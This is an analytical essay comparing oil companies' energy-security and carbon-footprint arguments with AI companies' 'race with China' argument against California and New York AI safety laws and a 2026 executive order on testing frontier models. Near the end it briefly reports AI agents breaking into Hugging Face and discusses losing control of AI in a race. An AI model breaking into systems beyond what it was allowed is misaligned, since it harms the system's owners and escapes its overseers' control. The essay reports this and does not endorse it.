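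Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, went further than Looney. In 2023 he told the BBC that cutting the world's oil and gas production would be "dangerous and irresponsible", which comes close to calling the cuts themselves reckless. He pointed out that when Europe bought up LNG in 2022, Pakistan and Bangladesh had to go without. In March 2024, Shell loosened its 2030 target for the carbon intensity of the energy it sells, from a 20 percent cut to a cut of between 15 and 20 percent, and dropped its target for 2035. It cited uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition and its decision to sell less electricity to households. At the same time, it set a new goal for reducing emissions from customers' use of its oil products.

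In 2025 Equinor, which is mostly owned by the Norwegian state, dropped its aim of putting half its investment into renewable and low-carbon energy by 2030. It gave purely commercial reasons, citing higher costs and slower markets.

Sawan was right that the shortage hurt poor countries. But energy security explains BP's first retreat better than its second, which came after the worst of the gas crisis had passed. It also doesn't explain why a company would invest less in wind farms, which produce energy too. Shareholders had noticed that oil was more profitable.

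### Consumer demand in ExxonMobil's advertisements

Long before the invasion, ExxonMobil had been telling Americans that they needed oil and gas. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) compares what the company and its predecessors, Exxon and Mobil, said about climate change in public and in private. It covers 76 advertisements, written to resemble editorials, that ran on the opinion page of The New York Times between 1972 and 2009, along with 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company employees.

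The researchers first used software to find words that were unusually common in one set of documents, as earlier researchers had done with tobacco lawyers' closing arguments. The internal documents are about twice as long as the advertisements. "Demand" appears 40 times in the advertisements and 21 times in the internal documents, so it is roughly four times as common in the advertisements. "Fossil fuel" appears 9 times in the advertisements and 144 times in the internal documents, so it is nearly eight times as common in the internal documents. "Consumers" appears 21 times in the advertisements and never in the internal documents. The researchers then used a program that groups words into topics by how often they occur together, and finally read the advertisements to identify the frames.

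Supran and Oreskes found three frames. The first presented climate science as unproven, and the second presented climate policy as a threat to prosperity. They call the third the "Fossil Fuel Savior" frame. In this frame, the public demands energy, only fossil fuels can supply enough of it, climate change is a "risk" that comes with meeting the demand, and technology will deal with it eventually. The advertisements published before Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999 contain the word "risk" three times. Those from 2000 onward mention the risks of climate change or greenhouse gases 46 times, about once per advertisement. The word allowed the company to sound concerned without saying that warming was happening.

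Much of the advice was for customers. A 2007 advertisement recommended heating and cooling the home efficiently and getting better gas mileage. Another, in 2008, called cars and trucks "opportunities to solve the world's energy and environmental challenges".

This argument resembles the choice argument that tobacco companies made in court, because in both cases the companies claim merely to supply what people want. But Supran and Oreskes noticed that tobacco companies told smokers they were free to quit, while ExxonMobil told drivers there was no realistic alternative to oil. ExxonMobil's claim weakens the case for blaming drivers, since people without an alternative have little choice. Even drivers who choose freely can't consent to the risks of climate change on behalf of other people, such as a farmer in Bangladesh who has no car.

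The argument has nevertheless worked in court at least once. When California cities sued five oil companies over climate damage, a lawyer for Chevron argued in 2018 that the cause of emissions was "the way people are living their lives". The judge dismissed the case, asking whether it would be fair to ignore "our own responsibility in the use of fossil fuels". An appeals court set the dismissal aside in 2020 because the judge needed to reconsider whether the case belonged in federal court.

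Some of the contrast between the documents is unsurprising, because any company talks more about customers in an advertisement and more about carbon dioxide in a scientific memo. Supran and Oreskes, who are prominent critics of ExxonMobil, grant that consumer demand is a real part of the problem. Their stronger evidence is that the advertisements in the Times rarely stated the connection between Exxon's main business and rising carbon dioxide, which was recognized in an internal memo from 1982.

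### BP's carbon footprint campaign

BP popularized the most successful phrase for the idea of individual responsibility, the personal "carbon footprint", which means the amount of greenhouse gas that a person's activities produce. It promoted the phrase between 2004 and 2006 in "beyond petroleum", an American advertising campaign that cost more than $100 million a year, and offered a footprint calculator on its website. BP returned to the theme in 2019 with a campaign called "Know your Carbon Footprint".

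A carbon footprint is a useful measurement, since it can teach someone that one long flight outweighs months of careful recycling. BP's choice of whom to measure is more questionable. A household can't decide what its power company burns or whether its town has a bus service, and BP's own footprint, including the fuel it sold, would have been larger than many countries'. According to Supran and Oreskes, all the major oil companies ignored or disclaimed responsibility for emissions from customers' use of their products until 2020.

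### Experiments on fossil fuel advertising

Amazeen, Sovacool and colleagues (2025), in *The “Future of Energy”?*, tested whether one advertisement changed beliefs. ExxonMobil had placed the advertisement, which looked like an article, on The New York Times' website in 2018. It described company researchers working to turn algae into fuel. The advertisement was still online in March 2025, according to ExxonKnews' *News outlets can’t run ‘native’ Exxon ads without misleading the public* (2025), published by a group that campaigns against oil companies. ExxonMobil had stopped funding the algae research about two years earlier.

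The researchers randomly assigned 1,045 Americans to five groups, including a control group. Some participants saw social media posts containing the advertisement, with or without a label saying it was paid for. Some first saw a warning about misleading messages from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, which the researchers call an inoculation. The advertisement shifted beliefs in ExxonMobil's favor. The label helped people recognize it as advertising but, as Amazeen told the University of Cambridge, didn't help them recognize that it was biased and misleading. The warning reduced but didn't eliminate the advertisement's influence.

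The experiment is good evidence that a single advertisement can affect what people believe about an oil company, at least while they are answering a survey. It is weaker evidence about the security argument, because the advertisement promised a cleaner product and participants did not have to weigh the climate against a heating bill or a war.

Experiments on individual responsibility are closer to BP's campaign. Supran and Oreskes cite one by Palm and colleagues, who showed people messages about changing their own behavior to limit climate change. The messages made participants less willing to act or to support candidates who favor climate action, and less trusting of climate scientists. People seem to resent being told what to do. In experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that support for a carbon tax fell when people could also choose a painless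 measure, such as enrolling households in green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the painless measure would achieve and played down the cost of the tax.

These results suggest that talk of carbon footprints could weaken support for regulation even among people who accept climate science. However, none of the messages came from an oil company, and a small effect in a survey may not persist in an election campaign where voters hear from both sides.

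### Renewable energy and the war with Iran

Supporters of renewable energy argue that it also improves security, because no one can embargo sunlight and a country that runs on it doesn't need Russian fuel or tanker deliveries. Europe's experience in 2022 gave this some support. Wind and solar together generated 22 percent of the EU's electricity that year, more than gas did, and Europe didn't have to use scarce gas to make that electricity. After Pakistan lost LNG to European buyers, Pakistanis installed so many solar panels that the country now needs much less imported fuel.

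The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, has strengthened that argument. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had been passing through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Hormuz and the Energy Transition*. The war nearly halted ship traffic there. Otchere (2026) reported in *War in the Middle East made the case for renewables* that the strait normally carries more than a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and a fifth of its LNG. Oil briefly cost more than $119 a barrel, and governments released a record amount from their emergency reserves.

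Ash's *Energy dominance or dependence?* (2026) recounted that a deal between Trump and Iran collapsed in July and the strait closed again. The Atlantic Council's *Dire straits* (2026) urged officials to plan for an extended crisis. The strait was still mostly closed at the end of July.

In 2022 the hostile country was the seller, Russia, so the obvious remedy was to buy from friendly countries. In 2026 much of the LNG stuck behind the Strait of Hormuz belonged to Qatar, which is friendly to the United States and Europe, but its customers still couldn't get their cargoes. American exporters can fairly reply that their own tankers don't pass through Hormuz. That addresses the worry about supply but not about price, because oil trades on a world market and a blockade in the Gulf raises the price of gasoline in Texas however much oil Texas produces.

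In April, Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, called it an "immense irony" that those who had fought to keep the world dependent on fossil fuels were "inadvertently supercharging the global renewables boom", according to Nelder (2026) in *Will the Iran war accelerate the energy transition?*. But Salvador (2026), in *Middle East energy shock drives renewables push and fossil-fuel safeguards*, found that governments were expanding domestic energy while also protecting their fossil fuel supplies. Doing both is sensible because reserves and replacement cargoes can cover a shortage next month, while wind farms and better insulation take years but make later shortages less harmful.

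Renewable energy has security problems of its own. China makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels. This dependence is milder than dependence on fuel, because the panels already on Pakistani roofs would keep working for decades if China stopped selling them, whereas a gas power station stops when its fuel runs out. Electricity can't yet do everything that oil does. Worland (2026), in *The Strait of Hormuz Is Exposing a Blind Spot*, singled out jet fuel as neglected in the energy transition. And solar panels produce least in a northern winter, when people most need heat.

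### High prices and the security frame

Energy prices usually rise at the same time as oil and gas companies start talking about energy security, so it is hard to tell whether the prices or the argument changes policy. Experiments on fossil fuel advertising don't settle this, because none showed people a security argument while varying what they paid for energy.

A rough comparison of American decisions suggests that the industry's energy security argument was not the main influence on policy. In March 2022, with prices soaring, Biden promised Europe more LNG. In January 2024 Russia was still fighting in Ukraine and the industry was making much the same argument about it, but Biden paused the permits. American gas had averaged $6.45 per million British thermal units in 2022 and only $2.53 in 2023, and the European price had fallen to about a tenth of its peak. If the argument had been the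 main influence, it should have worked about as well in 2024. Biden also wanted the votes of young people who cared about the climate, so cheaper gas may not be the whole explanation, but it probably made the pause possible. A different president reversed the pause in 2025, without a price spike or a better argument.

The argument that oil and gas provide security and affordability probably influences how governments respond to high prices more than whether they respond. A family that can't pay its heating bill wants help, but it has no particular reason to want a new gas export plant in Louisiana, which would open years later and might raise gas prices for Americans. Insulation, a tax on oil profits or a solar panel could also help. Gas companies have to persuade people that more gas is the remedy, and in 2022 they only partly succeeded. European governments bought the gas, but they also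 taxed the profits and sped up permits for wind and solar power.

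## The race with China as an argument against state AI laws

AI companies warn that regulating them would help China, much as American gas companies warned in 2024 that pausing export permits would help Russia. The stakes they describe are higher than a winter gas shortage, because in their view a country that loses the AI race might never catch up. In 2024 and 2025, companies and their allies used this argument against two bills in California and one in New York, and in favor of a federal ban on such state laws. They stopped only one of the three bills, and the governor who vetoed it didn't mention China in explaining his decision.

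### From Beijing's plan to OpenAI's

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted a first-mover advantage, so Americans didn't invent the rivalry. But it also admitted that China lagged in algorithms and high-end chips. It wanted China to have AI laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing safety by 2025, which suggests that it saw regulation as part of becoming a leader.

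Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article isn't neutral, since it draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a prominent critic of talk of an AI race. But Transformer's main funder has also paid for research groups that helped shape American restrictions on chip sales to China, so Transformer has ties to more than one side of the debate.

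Mark Zuckerberg used the argument before the Senate in April 2018, after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on 87 million Facebook users. When a senator asked what laws might prevent another such scandal, he said that companies should get special consent for face recognition, but that Americans had to be free to innovate or they would fall behind Chinese competitors with different rules. In an exchange published by Senator Sullivan's office, he called Chinese internet companies a "real strategic and competitive threat". Photographs of his notes also showed a prepared answer about splitting up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* described this as surprising from someone who had spent years courting the Chinese government.

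Nobody at that hearing accused Facebook of building a dangerous AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has traced how companies also used the race argument against antitrust and privacy rules, so they were using it before there were any AI safety laws to oppose. This suggests that they find the argument useful whatever the accusation, though it doesn't make the argument false.

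By 2023 the argument was familiar in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a recurring theme. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked senators for "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

The fullest version of this argument came in OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the Trump administration, which was collecting proposals for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030 and that the American lead was narrowing. He argued that China benefited from "regulatory arbitrage", since states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI wanted companies that joined a voluntary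 federal program to be exempt from state rules on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Lehane named California's SB 1047 as an example, although the governor had vetoed it six months earlier. According to Transformer, the submission mentions China more than 30 times and connects it to every proposal, including one to let companies train their models on copyrighted work.

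### How caution becomes the reckless choice

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. China is trying to build the most powerful AI before the United States does.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
3. Safety rules slow down American developers but not Chinese ones.
4. Safety rules therefore put Americans in more danger than they prevent.

Like the energy security argument, the China argument doesn't require anyone to deny the danger. It gets stronger as AI looks more dangerous, because a more dangerous technology is worse for an enemy to control. Its supporters can also use it to accuse their critics of recklessness. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote, in an essay against safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, applied this argument to the military in an order to adopt AI faster,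 writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't reliably do what people intend.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, a law professor in China, points out that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down, and going faster makes the country safer on balance. If any of these is false, the case against regulation fails, even if China is racing as hard as it can.

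### SB 1047

SB 1047, written by the state senator Scott Wiener, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut down any model they controlled. The bill also would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes "critical harm" as mass casualties or incidents causing at least $500 million in damage.

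Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations opposed the bill, predicting that it would hamper innovation and make California and America less competitive, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Andreessen's venture capital firm paid for the website stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents also told Fortune (2024) that the bill was vague, would hurt startups, and might make developers liable for what customers did with their models.

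In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once. It mainly objected that regulating frontier AI is a matter of national security and therefore a job for the federal government. It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the San Francisco Bay Area, who feared that companies would leave California. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked for changes to the bill. After Wiener made some of them, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

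Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also said it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model and wasn't based on enough evidence. He didn't mention China, and the only race he referred to was the one "to regulate a technology still in its infancy".

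Newsom also rejected the argument closest to the race argument, replying "I disagree" to people who said that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He did worry about curtailing innovation, and he began by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. But that was a governor's concern for a local industry, and it didn't depend on competition with China. Newsom may have had other reasons that he didn't give, including the views of wealthy supporters in Silicon Valley, but nothing on the record shows that the race argument led to the veto.

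### The federal moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. It would have preempted safety laws and laws on matters such as hiring discrimination, without replacing them with federal rules.

Supporters of the moratorium repeatedly invoked China. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, said when announcing a hearing that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes similar statements from lobbyists, including the head of a trade group who called the moratorium "important in the race against China". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a patchwork of state laws would give China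 a chance to surge ahead. He later portrayed the critics themselves as a danger to the country, accusing Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers who wanted more regulation of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

The House vote is weak evidence that the China argument persuaded anyone, because the moratorium was a short passage in a huge tax and spending bill that passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

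In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and then agreed to shorten it to five years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once they had clearly lost. Still, the moratorium failed in a Senate that Republicans controlled. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who had negotiated the shorter version and then abandoned it, said Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting children and artists until it had passed protections of its own. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected that the moratorium took away their powers.

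None of these people had to deny that there was a race with China. AI companies use the race argument to answer the charge that they are risking a catastrophe. But Blackburn was worried about chatbots that harm children and software that copies a singer's voice, and it is hard to explain why America needs either to stay ahead of China.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended making companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this approach. In August 2025, while the bill was pending, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter that did not name SB 53. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain from rules that burdened their American competitors.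 He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if such regulations had encumbered California's aerospace industry.

The actual Space Race is poor support for his argument. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA stopped sending people into space for about 20 months while engineers redesigned the capsule. The Americans still reached the moon first, and a second fire might have ended the program.

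By September the bill's supporters had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", as the California State Assembly (2025) put it. They dropped independent audits and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto, and said it protected the public while letting the AI industry keep growing.

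New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June. Opponents included the super PAC Leading the Future, which said such laws would open the door for China. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after getting legislators to agree to bring it close to California's law. About a week before she signed, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul said the two states were creating a common standard while the federal government lagged behind, which also answered the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The law takes effect in January 2027.

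| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, with parts redacted | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | No, though the legislature's first version had one |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
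| Deadline for reporting serious safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

The companies lost the votes on SB 53 and RAISE, but they got rid of the provisions they disliked most. The changes match their complaints about audits, liability and conflicting rules so closely that there is little reason to credit their argument about the race with China.

State officials may be the wrong audience for the race argument. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favors restraint in foreign policy, reported that the argument seems especially effective at the national level, and that economic arguments were also widely used against SB 1047. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, told the magazine that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Lobbyists have an incentive to learn what works, but they also have to justify their fees, and the moratorium failed in the Senate.

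News coverage from outside the United States also suggests that companies rely more on older arguments. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied 100 articles about the negotiations over the European Union's AI law and three international AI summits. They found 249 instances of what they consider corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies' interests. The narratives that most often accompanied these were "regulation stifles innovation", "red tape" and "national interest". Companies in other industries could use the first two just as well. The articles don't cover American state laws, and the counts don't show whether the narratives convinced anyone.

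### Opposite policies on chips

People who agree that America must win the race disagree about selling China the chips it needs to compete. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants strict export controls, and said at an event in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should be controlled but saw an opportunity to get the rest of the world using American technology. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also preferred having Chinese AI run on American chips to giving China a reason to build its own chips.

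The two sides disagree about what winning means. Selling chips to China helps a rival if the goal is to build AGI first, but it helps the United States if the goal is for most of the world to depend on American products. Biden's officials mostly took the first view and restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. Trump's officials have leaned toward the second, and in December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its fairly advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government got a quarter of the revenue.

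Each company's view also suits its business. Nvidia earns money from the chips it sells to China, while Anthropic sells nothing there and would face weaker competitors if Chinese developers had fewer chips. This doesn't show that either is insincere. But people can cite the race with China to support either banning chip sales or expanding them, so the race can't settle that question by itself. It doesn't settle the question of state laws either, since Anthropic takes one of the most hawkish positions on China and still supports SB 53.

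### Whether China is racing

China's recent policy gives the race argument less support than its 2017 plan did. The State Council's 2025 "AI+" plan is mainly about getting factories, hospitals and other organizations to use AI. According to Transformer, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The five-year plan released in March 2026 does mention exploring paths toward general AI, but cautiously. The government also hasn't concentrated the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

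*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), goes further and calls the story of a race between the US and China for global dominance largely "a fiction". He thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

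Those companies can fairly reply that they compete with Chinese companies rather than with planning documents. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and a Chinese company could do so without a government program, as American companies are trying to. Transformer notes that Zhipu has raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is one of the smaller Chinese competitors, and Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years. So capable Chinese companies are chasing American ones, even though Beijing is probably not running a secret Manhattan Project.

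China also regulates its AI companies. Since August 2023, anyone offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to follow national rules. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must assess its security and register it with the government, in practice before release. Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated content. Much of this regulation is censorship, which California shouldn't copy, but censoring a model also takes time and money. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said that Biden's executive order on AI had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". China's rules were already stricter in most respects than Biden's order, which mainly required developers to report on their safety tests.

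### How long a lead lasts

The race argument depends on the United States keeping a lasting lead over China, and its recent leads haven't lasted. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in the thirteen months to early 2025. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that freely downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer.

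Arbel and Tokson explain why a lead in AI is hard to keep. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Competitors can also train on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. America has led in stealth aircraft for decades, as the West has in the machines that make the most advanced chips, but those leads depend on factories and skills that are much harder to copy than software.

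Both sides can cite a three-month gap in their favor. Abiri thinks it is foolish to give up permanent safeguards for an advantage that disappears so quickly. A company can answer that such a small lead leaves no room for delay. But American companies lost most of their lead in 2024, when no state had a law on the safety of frontier AI, so such laws can't have caused the loss.

### What the laws would cost

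How much a safety law reduces the American lead depends on the kind of delay it causes. Suppose that Chinese models are 26 weeks behind, and that a law makes American developers test each finished model for two extra weeks before releasing it. If they work on the next model in the meantime, every release comes two weeks late and the lead falls once, to 24 weeks. If the law instead requires paperwork that slows all their research by 5 percent, they lose about five weeks every two years and could eventually lose the lead.

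SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, so it is hardly a law of either kind. In his letter to Newsom, Lehane wrote that the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI had just promised to sign, already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. If so, California was adding little work. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements.

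SB 1047 would have burdened developers more. An analysis for the California State Assembly called its requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. That was a reasonable description of the safety plan requirements, but nobody knew what courts would consider an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and a cautious lawyer might have held back a model for months to be sure. The companies' complaint about uncertainty was therefore fair, but it did not depend on competition with China.

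Abiri argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability. Most of the research he cites for this concerns environmental rules, including a review that found they generally have small effects on competitiveness. Frontier AI moves much faster than the car industry, so this research is weak evidence that AI laws would help developers, though it is better evidence against the assumption that regulation must severely harm an industry.

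SB 1047 might even have protected the American lead. It would have required companies' safety plans to include cybersecurity measures against model theft. If stealing and copying American work is one of the main ways that China catches up, those measures could have slowed it down, which weakens the claim that the law would have helped China.

### The case for staying ahead

Some people make the race argument out of fear, and their version is better than the lobbyists'. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI first, keep the necessary chips from their rivals, and offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining. He fears that an authoritarian government with better AI could dominate the world. Such a government could also watch all its citizens at once and enforce its orders with AI instead of relying on soldiers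 who might refuse to shoot. It might therefore never fall, unlike most past dictatorships.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year in *Situational Awareness* that AI would soon be able to do AI research, so a lead of months could become an overwhelming military advantage. He also saw a lead as a safety measure, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a dangerous model, while one only two months ahead might not dare to. Aschenbrenner has since started an investment fund that profits from the AI build-out he recommended, though that has no bearing on whether he is right.

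Neither Amodei's argument nor Aschenbrenner's is much use against SB 53, because anyone who agreed with either man would want more supervision of AI companies than California has proposed. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium as far too blunt and asked for a national transparency standard instead. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take charge of building AGI and complained that AI companies' security was so poor that they were practically handing their secrets to China.

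Arbel and Tokson reply to Aschenbrenner that self-improving AI will probably run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, so competitors can catch up. They may be right, but Rendall and colleagues think that the early stages of self-improvement have arguably begun. Faster progress would also make a short lead more valuable. If some ability of AI systems doubles every four months, a country three months ahead has about 1.7 times as much of it as its rival. If the ability doubles every month, the same country has eight times as much. This is the best reason to take a three-month gap seriously, and it would count heavily against a law that shortened the lead by two months.

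A lead in AI counts for much less if the leader can't control what it builds. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race: the United States might lose, fear of losing might push one side into a war, or neither country might win because people lose control of the AI. A race makes losing control more likely by rewarding whoever spends less time on testing. Agents belonging to an American company broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so American ownership does not by itself prevent harm.

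Critics also worry that talking about a race will start one. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more, although both might have preferred to go slower. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with a first sentence about a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Proponents can answer that China's leaders will pursue AI whatever Americans call it, and that they are more likely to negotiate with a country that is ahead. Both may be true, but the United States shouldn't need to stop its own states from limiting AI in order to negotiate limits with China.

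## The race with China in the White House's decisions of 2026

The race argument failed to persuade a Senate majority in 2025, but in May 2026 only President Trump needed persuading. On May 21 he called off an executive order on testing frontier AI about three hours before he was to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a slightly weaker version on June 2. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had often warned Washington about China, asked the industry to slow down, and officials answered him with the race argument.

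### The order Trump cancelled

The order was a response to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which was very good at finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Most of the draft directed government agencies to strengthen their own defenses. The disputed part was a voluntary arrangement for AI developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release, so that officials could find software flaws and get them patched first. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to be included.

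According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), on May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order the following afternoon. Some executives were already flying to Washington when the White House cancelled the event. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in March, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. PYMNTS reported that Musk denied pressing for the cancellation.

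Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he didn't want to endanger that lead. This is much better evidence that the race argument affected a decision than Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, because Newsom hadn't mentioned China. But a source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" and the order was something wanted by "doomers", meaning people who expect AI to end in disaster. Both explanations may be right. A president who dislikes regulation will find most arguments against it persuasive, and competition with China sounds like a better reason in public than a dislike of regulation.

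One industry source also raised two practical objections that had nothing to do with beating China. The source didn't see why the Treasury should lead the search for flaws in software when other agencies normally do that work, and wondered if a company that had given a model to the US government could still share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

The industry wasn't united, either. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order, and that the campaign against the order succeeded by appealing to officials who already favored fast development, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The race argument may have worked mainly by giving these officials a reason to do what they already wanted.

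### The draft and Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called it "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico had published the day after the cancellation. The main change was to the period of advance access.

| | Draft cancelled on May 21 | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's advance access | Up to 90 days before release | Up to 30 days before release to other "trusted partners" |
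| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing of models | Not authorized | Not authorized, in the same words |
| Choice of models to test | NSA, using classified tests | NSA, using classified tests |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Led by the Treasury | Led by the Treasury |

The opponents therefore got the period cut by 60 days, from 90 to 30. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, press coverage treated the length of the period as a major sticking point and the cut as critical to calming the industry. If American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, holding back a finished model for 90 days would take away half of that lead for the company's customers, and holding it back for 30 days would take away a sixth. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted Trump to sign the original draft, concede that losing 90 days matters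 in a fast-moving race. They also doubt that the government has enough testers, since companies had recently released six models in three months.

But the delay would probably have been shorter than 90 days. Developers already spend weeks testing a finished model, often with the government's help, and the government could have used its access during those weeks. Developers could also have kept working on their next model in the meantime. A company that thought the wait would let a Chinese competitor catch up could have declined to take part. The objection to 90 days was reasonable, but it was a reason to negotiate the number of days, which is more or less what happened.

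The public may still have to wait more than 30 days for a model. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), places the 30 days before a developer releases a model to other "trusted partners". Just Security points out that many news reports wrongly described this as a 30-day wait before public release. The order doesn't define trusted partners or limit how long they can have a model before the public does.

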